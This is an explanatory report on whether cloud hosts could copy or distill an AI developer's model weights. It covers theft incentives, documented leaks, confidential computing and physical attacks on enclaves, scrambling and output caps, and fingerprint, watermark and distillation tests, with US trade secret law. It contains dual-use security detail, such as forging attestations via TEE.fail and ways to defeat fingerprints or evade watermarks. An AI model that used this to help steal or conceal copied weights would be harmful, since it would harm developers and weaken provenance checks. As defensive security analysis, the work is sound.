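Anthropic now suggests that companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, a developer that followed this suggestion could leave them out of its security planning. The reasoning holds for catastrophic misuse, since a host that followed the same safety rules would presumably keep a stolen model's safeguards in place, but the host could still use the model to catch up with the developer.

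### What a large host would gain and lose

Habryka himself considered a theft unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it at about 50%. He put the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. If the three were equally likely and independent, that would be about 2% each. If the 6% stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be about 27%:

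1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 0.27

These are one person's guesses, and an attempt could fail. But even a small probability could justify a lot of spending on security. If a theft would cost a developer $10 billion (an illustrative figure), a 6% annual chance of an attempt would mean an expected loss of up to $600 million a year. The low estimate doesn't show that Anthropic kept its old promise, which covered certain kinds of attacker however unlikely they were to try.

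The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that Microsoft would never take the risk, because getting caught would reduce its market value by far more than it could gain, and the executives responsible could go to prison. Habryka responded that theft might be worth the risk if 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best AI model, stealing Claude's weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was 10%.

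The theft would pay, in purely financial terms, if

s × g > c × L

where s is the share of the company's value that depends on having the best model, g the increase in its chance of having it, c the chance of getting caught and L the share of its value it would lose if caught. In Habryka's scenario the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. The theft would therefore pay if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. If the chance of getting caught were 50%, a loss of more than 6% would be enough to make it a bad bet.

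Habryka's figure for g seems high. A host couldn't openly sell a stolen model, because the developer might recognise it. The copy would also lose value within months as new models came out. The host would mostly have to study the copy or use it to train its own models, and it could get some of the same benefit from a licence or from logged outputs at much lower risk.

The host would probably also lose the developer's business, which for the largest hosts is worth tens of billions of dollars, and any stake it held in the developer could fall in value. Banks, governments and other cloud customers would wonder whether their data was safe. A large cloud company would probably lose far more than it gained, which is a good reason to think it is unlikely to steal weights deliberately.

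The argument is weaker for a small host with few other customers, which has less reputation to protect. Executives may also take risks that are bad for shareholders, especially if their own jobs depend on an AI division that is falling behind. Habryka gave the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the enormous cost of getting caught. An employee who steals weights to sell them doesn't bear the company's losses.

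Governments have different incentives. RAND warns that weights are considerably harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power to run operations at home. A host in such a country might have to cooperate with those services even if it gained nothing.

### Leaks through partners

The documented leaks involve people at partner organisations, not a decision by a large host. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The customer had received the weights legitimately, as a host does, and one careless or disloyal employee was enough to make them permanently public. But the customer was not a cloud company, and Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had shared quite freely.

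Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in a similar way in March 2023, after giving the weights to outside researchers. RAND cites both incidents to support its claim that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

An unconfirmed 2026 report describes unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through a vendor's environment. Someone who can use a model doesn't necessarily have its weights, so the report, even if correct, is not evidence that anyone copied them.

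Large hosts have also failed to protect their own secrets. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google, which has a strong reputation for security, with more than 500 documents about chip design. In 2023, according to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, through an Azure access token with overly broad permissions. At one byte per parameter, 38 terabytes would hold 38 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

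## Can technical safeguards keep the host out?

Confidential computing can stop a host's administrators from reading a developer's weights, and on recent Nvidia chips the slowdown can be as little as 1–3%. It doesn't reliably stop a host that tampers with its own hardware. It also leaves most telemetry exposed, and it hides conversations from the host only if the developer encrypts those too. Other safeguards fill some of these gaps, but several work only if the host largely follows the rules.

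### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing depends on an enclave, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides the machine among tenants. A program inside the enclave can read its memory, but the host's administrators can't.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model this way. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) The main steps are:

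1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key, K, and uploads them to the host's storage. The host can copy the encrypted file but can't use it.
2. The host starts an enclave with a program that loads and runs models. The program contains no secrets, so both companies can inspect it.
3. The hardware calculates a measurement of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a document containing the measurement and the public key. This document is the attestation.
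4. The developer's key service checks the attestation. If everything is in order, it encrypts K with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers K with its private key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts to answer requests.

In symbols, the attestation A and the developer's reply C are

A = Sign(H(code), n, pk)

C = Encrypt_pk(K)

where H(code) is the measurement, pk is the enclave's public key and n is a random number that the developer chose for this exchange. The host's network carries both messages, but the host can't decrypt C because the private key never leaves the enclave.

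According to Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the recipient of an attestation must check that its signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches an approved version of the program. The recipient must also check that the random number is new, so that no one can reuse an old attestation.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one chip maker's design, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will pass the check every time, so the developer has to review the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the host each compile the source separately and compare the results. If only the host compiled it, the developer couldn't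 be sure that the host hadn't added a way to extract the weights.

An enclave on the main processor isn't enough, because the model runs on GPUs. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The processor and the GPU each have a protected area and encrypt the data that passes between them. A developer can also attach a chip that doesn't support confidential computing to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

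The developer must also decide where to keep K. The host's key service is the most convenient place, but someone who controlled the service, or the developer's account on it, could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs a key service on its own machines avoids this risk, but has to build and secure the service. The developer could also generate K inside the enclave and never let it out, which RAND requires at its higher security levels. This is the hardest option to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load.

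### How much it slows a model

Two studies compared the same Nvidia machines with and without confidential computing: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

| Study | Chip | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with well-configured software | About 1–3% |
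| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference with standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference | 13–27% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. Yin and Wang found that the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from sending data and commands between the CPU and the GPU, because each message must be encrypted and adds a fixed delay. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a step that sent about 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When they bundled the commands, the slowdown fell to 4%.

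Better software therefore recovers much of the loss. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of it in one test by changing a single setting, and up to 92% with a larger change when the machine was handling many requests. They also cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on an older Nvidia chip, the H200, shrank as the software processed longer inputs and more requests at once.

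Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Neither study measured a model spread over several servers, so the largest models could slow down more than either study found.

The difference matters in a large hosting deal. Anthropic is renting capacity from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month. If all of it ran in confidential mode, a 3% loss of speed would waste about $93 million a month, and a 27% loss would waste about $840 million.

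### Who uses it to protect weights

Companies have promoted confidential computing mainly as a way to protect customers' data. The clearest large deployment that also protects a developer's model is Google's Gemini, which Google offers on machines in customers' own data centres, where the customer is the host. In April 2026, when this version was in preview on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Nvidia emphasised that the machines' operators couldn't see prompts or fine-tuning data. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reports that the arrangement also protects the code in the Gemini models and lets model owners guard against unauthorised access.

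Google also previewed the first cloud machines with confidential Blackwell GPUs that month. NVIDIA said they protect models as well as prompts. The machines use a smaller GPU than those OpenAI uses to run ChatGPT on Google Cloud. NVIDIA did not mention confidential computing when it described OpenAI's deployment.

*CloakLM* reports that most inference runs without confidential computing, and attributes this to delays of roughly 10–20%. The more recent measurements suggest that a developer with good engineers could avoid most of that delay.

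Privacy may lead to wider use of secure enclaves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives a roughly 70% chance that by mid-2027 both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services that hide users' conversations even from the provider. The enclaves that protect those conversations could also hold the model weights, so a thief would have to break the same protection to steal the weights.

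### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat several enclave designs by attaching a cheap device to its memory.

| Attack | What it affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 |
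| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | About $1,000 |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both Battering RAM and WireTap. The TEE.fail estimate comes from the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

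TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor's enclave, as SecurityWeek reported. The attack can extract the secret keys that sign attestations. A host with such a key could forge an attestation, and the developer's key service might then send K to an unprotected machine.

The chip makers responded that their products were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full solution would need new encryption hardware inside the processor.

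*TEE Anchor* also points out that servers in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This helps against outside intruders, but the host employs the guards and can give its own technicians access.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server chip. Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights by analysing encrypted memory.

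Confidential computing has other gaps that matter for large models. Nvidia's GPUs restrict access to their main memory but don't encrypt it, so someone who gets past the restriction can read the weights. The host also runs the software that connects GPUs within a server, and Yin and Wang found that a tenant's attestation didn't cover this software or its settings. Traffic between racks of servers isn't protected either, so the developer has to encrypt it separately.

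RAND's SL4, a security level meant to withstand leading state hackers, calls for enclaves that resist physical attacks. According to elsiejang1, RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs didn't yet have this protection. The 2025 attacks showed that the processors used alongside GPUs weren't protected well enough either.

Confidential computing is still useful against a host. An administrator who might otherwise be able to copy a running model's weights remotely usually has to open a server or exploit a flaw in the chip, which takes more skill and is more likely to be noticed by other people. It protects much better against a dishonest employee than against a company that has decided to steal the weights.

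### When the host also designs the chip

Confidential computing requires the developer to trust the chip maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what a user of AMD's system assumes, including that AMD hasn't built in a back door, keeps its root keys secret and supplies genuine certificates.

When a developer rents Nvidia GPUs with Intel or AMD processors, the chip makers are separate from the host. To forge an attestation, the host would have to break a chip's security or get help from its maker. Google and Amazon also rent out chips they designed themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. If attestation depended on those chips, the developer would be relying on the host's word that it couldn't see the developer's weights.

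Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't yet appear to offer confidential computing. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not support it, according to elsiejang1, who also found no public documentation that Trainium encrypts its on-chip memory as part of a similar system. Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework had listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level.

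Amazon instead uses Nitro, its system for keeping staff out of customers' machines. Nitro can attest which software is running before it decrypts the weights. But Amazon designed Nitro too, so a developer has to rely on Amazon's engineering and on outside reviews such as NCC Group's.

An attestation signed by the host is still useful, because an ordinary employee couldn't forge it if the host guarded its root keys properly. But the small group that controls those keys could forge one on an executive's orders, and the developer might never find out. A host could reduce this risk by letting independent experts examine its chip designs and by giving an outside organisation joint control of the root keys.

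Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. It could restrict its most sensitive models to chips that support confidential computing, but would then have less capacity to run them. As elsiejang1 points out, such a restriction becomes harder to follow as a developer adds more kinds of chip.

### Slowing or scrambling a copy

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can limit outgoing data without affecting customers. A service that sends 10 million 500-token answers a day, at about four bytes per token, sends 20 gigabytes a day. If the developer capped traffic at twice that amount, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 50 days to send out a one-terabyte model.

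A cap on outgoing data works well against an outside hacker or one of the developer's own employees, but not against the host. A cap in the developer's software wouldn't apply to data that the host took directly from the hardware, and a cap enforced by the host would depend on the host keeping its promise. A cap also does little to protect logged outputs, since a month of them would take up only 600 gigabytes and they have to leave the machine anyway.

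*CloakLM* makes a stolen copy hard to assemble. Serving software usually stores weights in long, orderly blocks of GPU memory, so someone who captures the raw contents can work out which piece belongs where. CloakLM scatters the pieces and can shuffle them again while the model runs. In tests on two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, the share of memory in orderly blocks fell from over 90% to under 3%.

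Without CloakLM, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from captured memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM didn't slow the models' answers, though it added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At the slower speed, copying a one-terabyte model over a single connection would take almost three hours. That might be long enough for an alarm to stop an outsider, but it would hardly hinder a host.

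CloakLM assumes that the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. On a rented cluster, the developer may control the operating system, but the host often controls the hypervisor. Anyone who can read the machine's record of where each piece of the model is stored can undo the scrambling. The researchers aimed to make theft more expensive, not impossible, and they tested models of at most 30 billion parameters.

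### Locked cages

A developer can also rent a locked section of a data centre, known as a cage, that only its own staff can open. The main weakness of confidential computing is that someone with physical access to a server can attach a device to its memory, and a cage makes that access harder to get. The two safeguards work best together, since a cage does not restrict a host that has administrative access over the network.

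Most of the cost is staff. Keeping two employees at a site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. A developer with 20 sites would need about 170 people. A company that spends billions on computing can afford this, but hosts may resist because they rely on repairing machines quickly and moving them between customers.

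A cage also needs power, cooling and network cables from the host, and the host can install meters outside the cage. Because the host owns the building, a cage delays the host's staff and produces evidence of a break-in, but can't keep them out forever.

### Hiding the text

Confidential computing can protect a model's weights while leaving its conversations readable to the host. In a common arrangement, the host decrypts a customer's prompt and passes it to the enclave. The host can't copy the weights, but it can log every prompt and answer and train an imitation model on them. To prevent this, the customer's software has to encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can read it, and the enclave has to encrypt the answer before sending it out.

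Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, present a system called Talaria that hides text from the host but leaves the weights with it. An enclave holds the customer's text as a table of numbers, E. The host's ordinary GPUs hold the weights, W, and do most of the calculation. Before the enclave sends anything to the GPUs, it adds a secret random mask, M:

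(E + M)W = EW + MW

The enclave subtracts MW from the result to get EW, the answer it needed. With single numbers, if the text is 3, the weight is 4 and the mask is 5, the host receives 8 (3 + 5) and returns 32 (8 × 4). The enclave subtracts 20 (5 × 4) and gets 12, the text times the weight.

The enclave has to compute MW without access to W. During setup, it sends the host a set of public masks, and the host multiplies each one by W and returns the results. For every new token, the enclave mixes the public masks in secret random proportions to make M, then mixes the stored results in the same proportions to get MW. The set is too small for anyone to work out W from the results.

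Without protection, an existing attack could reconstruct over 97.5% of the tokens in a prompt or answer from the model's intermediate calculations. With Talaria, it recovered 1.34% of prompt tokens on average, and the model's answers did not change. However, the tests used only attacks from earlier research. A host knows the public masks and could design an attack around them, so the protection may be weaker than these results suggest.

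Talaria also assumes that the host is curious but follows the protocol, and it excludes physical attacks on the enclave. It would be most useful for a managed model service, where the host already has the weights and the developer mainly wants to prevent distillation. Each request needs its own enclave, so the system processes different customers' prompts together less efficiently than usual. In theory, a host could compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Bicakci considers this several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

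Encrypting stored logs is much simpler. The serving software can encrypt each entry with the developer's public key, so that only the developer's private key can decrypt it. An employee of the host who later copies the logs won't be able to read them. This is ordinary cryptography and works well for stored files, but on a managed service, the host's software handles the text before encrypting it and could keep another copy. The developer gets much better protection if the encryption happens inside an enclave whose code it has checked.

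### What remains exposed, and what gets harder

Encryption hides the contents of a request but not the fact that someone made it. *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service from the AI developer Cohere, states that an observer can still see the timing and size of requests and which model they are for. The host also still controls when the machines run. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, so the host's power readings would probably reveal almost as much as they do without it.

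Confidential mode hides some detailed measurements. Nvidia disables its tools for recording what each part of a program does on the GPU, because they could leak protected data. Without these tools, a support engineer who wants to know why a model is slow may have to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine with a different model.

Abuse monitoring has a similar problem, because a host that can't read conversations can't look for someone using a model to plan a cyberattack. The developer could run an automated classifier inside the enclave and release only suspicious conversations to human reviewers. But every change to the classifier would change the program's measurement, so the developer would have to approve the new version before the enclave could get the key. On Bedrock, where Amazon's staff do the human review for Claude Fable 5, the reviewers would also need a way to decrypt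 flagged conversations. A developer that wanted to keep Amazon from reading them would have to review them itself or hire someone else to do it.

| Safeguard | Weights | Logged outputs | Telemetry | Support work and abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing for weights only | Keeps out administrators, but not all physical attacks | Leaves them exposed if the host handles the text | Hides detailed GPU readings; leaves power, timing and traffic exposed | Hinders debugging; monitoring can continue |
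| Confidential computing with encrypted conversations | Same as above | Keeps out administrators, but not all physical attacks | Same as above | Hinders both |
| Cap on outgoing data | Slows theft over the network; weak against the host | Little protection | Leaves it exposed | May delay large diagnostic files |
| CloakLM | Makes captured memory hard to use; fails if the host controls the hypervisor | No protection | Leaves it exposed | Little effect |
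| Talaria | No protection; the host holds them | Hides text from a host that follows the protocol | Leaves it exposed | Hinders abuse monitoring |
| Developer-held keys for logs | No protection | Protects stored logs, but not text that the host handles first | Leaves it exposed | The host's reviewers need the developer's help |
| Locked cage with the developer's staff | Hinders physical attacks, but not remote access | No protection if the host runs the service | Leaves power and network traffic exposed | Slows repairs; monitoring can continue |

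## Could anyone tell that a host had copied a model?

If a developer could examine a host's model directly, it could probably tell whether the host had copied the developer's weights. Showing that the host had trained a model on the developer's outputs would be harder, though in experiments one new test identified up to 79% of such models from their answers alone. But outsiders couldn't test a copy that the host kept for internal use, and some hosts have permission to learn from a developer's outputs.

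An investigator could be looking for three things:

- An exact copy of the weights contains the same numbers as the original.
- A fine-tuned copy starts from those numbers, and further training changes them, usually by small amounts.
- A student distilled from logs has its own weights and shares only its teacher's habits, such as its choice of words.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who has both files can spot an exact copy by comparing the numbers in them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for finding fine-tuned copies. It pairs each small computing unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model came from the other, the first unit pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Unrelated models pair up in random order, because training starts from random numbers. With only four units,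 the right order would come up by chance once in 24 tries, but the layers of a real model have thousands of units, so a chance match is far less likely.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of open models, even though one of the copies had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that the Mistral model leaked in January 2024 descended from Meta's Llama 2. Because someone could defeat this test by rearranging the weights, Zhu and colleagues built a second one that realigns the models first. This second test still detected copies after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact error rate.

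Other tests compare what happens inside the models as they process text. Tang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, use the way a model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer as a fingerprint. They report that this fingerprint survives fine-tuning, the removal of some parameters and merging with another model. However, *SELF* (2025) warns that some tests of a model's internals have high false-alarm rates, and that a dishonest accuser can make two unrelated models look similar by choosing the right inputs. A host would therefore have good reason to insist that a neutral party run the test.

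None of this helps much in detecting distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher because its training started from different random weights. A host that had trained a model on a tenant's logs could hand over that model's weights and pass their test.

### Fingerprints and canaries

A developer that can't get the suspect model's weights can still ask the model questions if the host offers it to the public. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. The developer knows the order in which its own model saw the training examples, so it can check whether the suspect model remembers the later ones better. An unrelated model would show no such pattern, because the order was random.

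The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned copies of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value, the probability of a result that strong if the models were unrelated, was about one in 100 million or lower. The test requires the probabilities that the suspected copy gives to each token, or enough queries to estimate them. General resemblance is a much worse guide, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that separately trained models that had learned from similar data could behave more alike than a model and its real copy.

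A developer can also plant a canary, a secret question that only its own model answers in a particular odd way. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer trains the model to respond to eight random strings with the same secret key. A suspect model that returns the key even once counts as a copy. A developer could plant a different canary in each host's copy, so that it could tell which host a stolen model came from.

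Canaries usually survive ordinary fine-tuning. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), almost all the models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept theirs. But a thief may also try to hide the copy. When Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, eight of the ten published fingerprinting schemes they tested failed completely. Fingerprints work better against someone who copies carelessly. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders used its answers to show that it derived from someone else's model.

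A distilled student wouldn't normally learn a canary, because no customer asks the secret question. For distillation, the more promising method is a watermark.

### Watermarks that survive training

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Suppose a model has written "the weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding words. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a common version, in which the software picks the token v with the highest value of

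R_v^(1/p_v)

Here p_v is the model's probability for the token, and R_v is a number between 0 and 1 that the key assigns to it. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the key gives it 0.5, its value is 0.31. If "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the key gives it 0.8, its value is 0.57, so the software picks "grey". Across many contexts, the software still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, so readers notice nothing. But anyone with the key can recalculate the R_v numbers and see that those of the chosen words are suspiciously high.

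*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that when 10% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked, a test with access to the student's weights gave a p-value below one in 10 billion. A test that used only the student's answers worked only when at least 10% of the data was watermarked.

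Sander and colleagues at Meta found that three kinds of watermark passed from a teacher model's written reasoning into a 3-billion-parameter student model. One was SynthID, which Google uses for Gemini. Their test was extremely sensitive, but it used the student's training text, which an outside investigator may not have.

In October 2026, largely the same team published a test that needs only the suspect's answers to new questions. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, compare those answers with text that the teacher writes under its real key and under many decoy keys, which it has never used for customers. They work out how each collection of text would change a small neutral model in training, and remove the changes that unmarked text would also cause. If the suspect learned from the teacher, what remains should resemble the real key's effect more than the decoys'.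 The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the real key ranks first against 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. At that false-alarm rate, the test caught 79% of 1,200 student models when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier test caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The trace was still detectable after reinforcement learning and compression. Further training on unmarked text weakened it in the student's answers, but it remained in the weights. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a mark passed to students even when the teacher only graded their answers, and it was still detectable after more training.

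A developer could make its mark easier for student models to learn, but this usually makes its answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improved this trade-off by favouring words that a student is most likely to learn. On school mathematics problems, the method reduced the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 with no extra loss of accuracy. The trace still weakened as the marked share of the training data fell.

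### Claude's watermark on hosted models

These results matter for hosts because Anthropic now marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark also appears in text from supported models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A host that trained on recent logs of those models would therefore train on marked text.

The watermark is weaker where the model has little freedom in its choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives factual passages and code as examples, and code is one of the things a competitor would most like to copy. A host that runs the serving software may also be able to avoid the watermark. The software needs the key to apply it, so the key may be on the host's machines. This type of watermark also affects which token the software picks, not the model's probabilities,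 so a student model trained on recorded probabilities instead of text would probably inherit little or no trace of it.

### Detecting distillation without a watermark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect

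A model's loss on a text is lower when the model assigns that text a higher probability. If a suspect model's loss on one candidate teacher's text fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions, but its loss on another's fell only from 1.1 to 1.0, the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles.

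| Test | What it needs from the suspect | Students detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, one-token watermark | Answers | 79% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token watermark | Answers | 45% | 0.1% |
| Rawat and colleagues, students they trained | Token probabilities and an earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19; 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher |
| Rawat and colleagues, public models | Token probabilities and an earlier version | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
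| Chen and Du | Token probabilities or predicted tokens | All | None, but the test can't measure rates below 2% |

All these students were much smaller than a model a large host would train. Rawat and colleagues detected all 12 of their students whose teachers wrote out their reasoning, but only one of the seven whose teacher didn't. With only the final answers from DeepSeek's R1, they could no longer identify it as a teacher. A developer testing for copies of its own model at least has the full reasoning.

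Chen and Du assume that the teacher's owner has a log of the questions the suspect's maker asked the teacher. With a managed service, the host may be the only one with that log. The developer could guess which conversations the host used, but testing a single example is almost useless. Such tests caught fewer than 10% of students at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Models also learn from each other's outputs, so a student model can pick up a teacher's traits through a third model. Rawat and colleagues found tentative signs that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1, and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1. A test that linked QwQ-32B to o1 wouldn't prove that Alibaba had used o1.

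### When a model gives the wrong name

A model's claim that another company made it does not prove copying, though people often treat it as proof. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models made such a claim, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most models that got their maker wrong named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The web has many chatbot conversations and articles about famous models, and a new model can learn from them that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT or Claude. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which a model refers users to another company's service, and links it to general training data that mention popular services. A wrong name may be a reason to run a better test. Since a host can easily train its model to give the right name, a correct answer proves little.

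### How much a positive test proves

The value of a positive result depends on how likely copying was in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the probability of copying after a positive test:

P = d × q / (d × q + f × (1 − q))

Here q is the probability, before the test, that a model is a copy, d is the share of copies the test catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Suppose a test catches 80% of copies and has a 1% false-alarm rate. If 5% of 2,000 suspect models are copies, it flags 80 of the 100 copies and 19 of the 1,900 other models. The probability that a flagged model is a copy is then 80/99, or about 81%. If only 1% are copies, the test flags 16 copies and about 20 other models, and the probability falls to about 45%.

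A lower false-alarm rate helps more than a higher detection rate. With 0.1% false alarms, a positive test would raise a 1% suspicion to 82% at the weaker detection rate from Chang and colleagues (45% of students), and to 89% at the stronger one. A negative result from the test that catches 80% of students would reduce a 5% suspicion to about 1%.

### When the suspect is a host

These calculations assume that someone can test the model. A host could use a stolen model only internally, to write training data, check its engineers' work or help design its next system. The developer might then see only that the host's products had improved faster than expected, which has many innocent explanations.

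The host also controls much of the other evidence. Before MiniMax released the model it was training, Anthropic traced the company's distillation campaign through details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, then compared the timing with MiniMax's published product plans. A host that copies stored logs sends the developer no requests, and it keeps the records of who opened those logs. On a rented cluster, the developer can record what its own software does, but an administrator working beneath that software may leave traces only in the host's systems. Someone who could order the copying might also be able to have those records deleted. Unless the contract gives the developer the right to inspect the host's records, its best hope may be an employee who reports the copying.

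Finding a model's habits in a host's own model doesn't establish anything improper if the host had a licence to distill it, as Apple does with Gemini. A host without a licence may have picked up Claude's habits by training on text that customers had published on the web. A developer could make a watermark more informative by using one key for outputs it licenses to a host and another for answers to the host's customers. Anthropic refers only to "our key", so it might not use separate keys. If a host's model carried a trace of the customers' key, a licence wouldn't explain it, but the developer would still have to rule out text that customers had published.

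## What does the law forbid a host to do with what it learns?

US trade secret law almost certainly forbids a host to copy a developer's weights and use them to compete. It probably also protects reasoning that the developer hides from customers. The developer has a much weaker claim over answers that customers have received, and may have none over a host's routine measurements of its own machines. Courts have made suppliers and partners pay heavily for misusing confidential access, but they disagree about how much a company owes when it has gained knowledge but hasn't yet profited from it.

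### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and most states have similar laws of their own. A model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, sets out the federal test. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.) Information is a trade secret if:

- people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means;
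- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
- it has economic value because it is secret.

A trade secret's owner has to prove that the information was not readily ascertainable. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million award because the trial judge had told jurors that the defendant bore the burden of proof on this point, according to Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026). A developer could easily meet this burden for its weights, but would find it harder for a fact such as a model's width, which outsiders have estimated from public interfaces.

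A company can break trade secret law by misusing a secret it obtained lawfully. Under the trade secret chapter of the U.S. Code (2021), a company may not use a secret without consent if it received the secret in circumstances that gave it a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. So a host that received a model to serve it to customers would probably break the law if it also ran the model privately to generate training data for a competing model.

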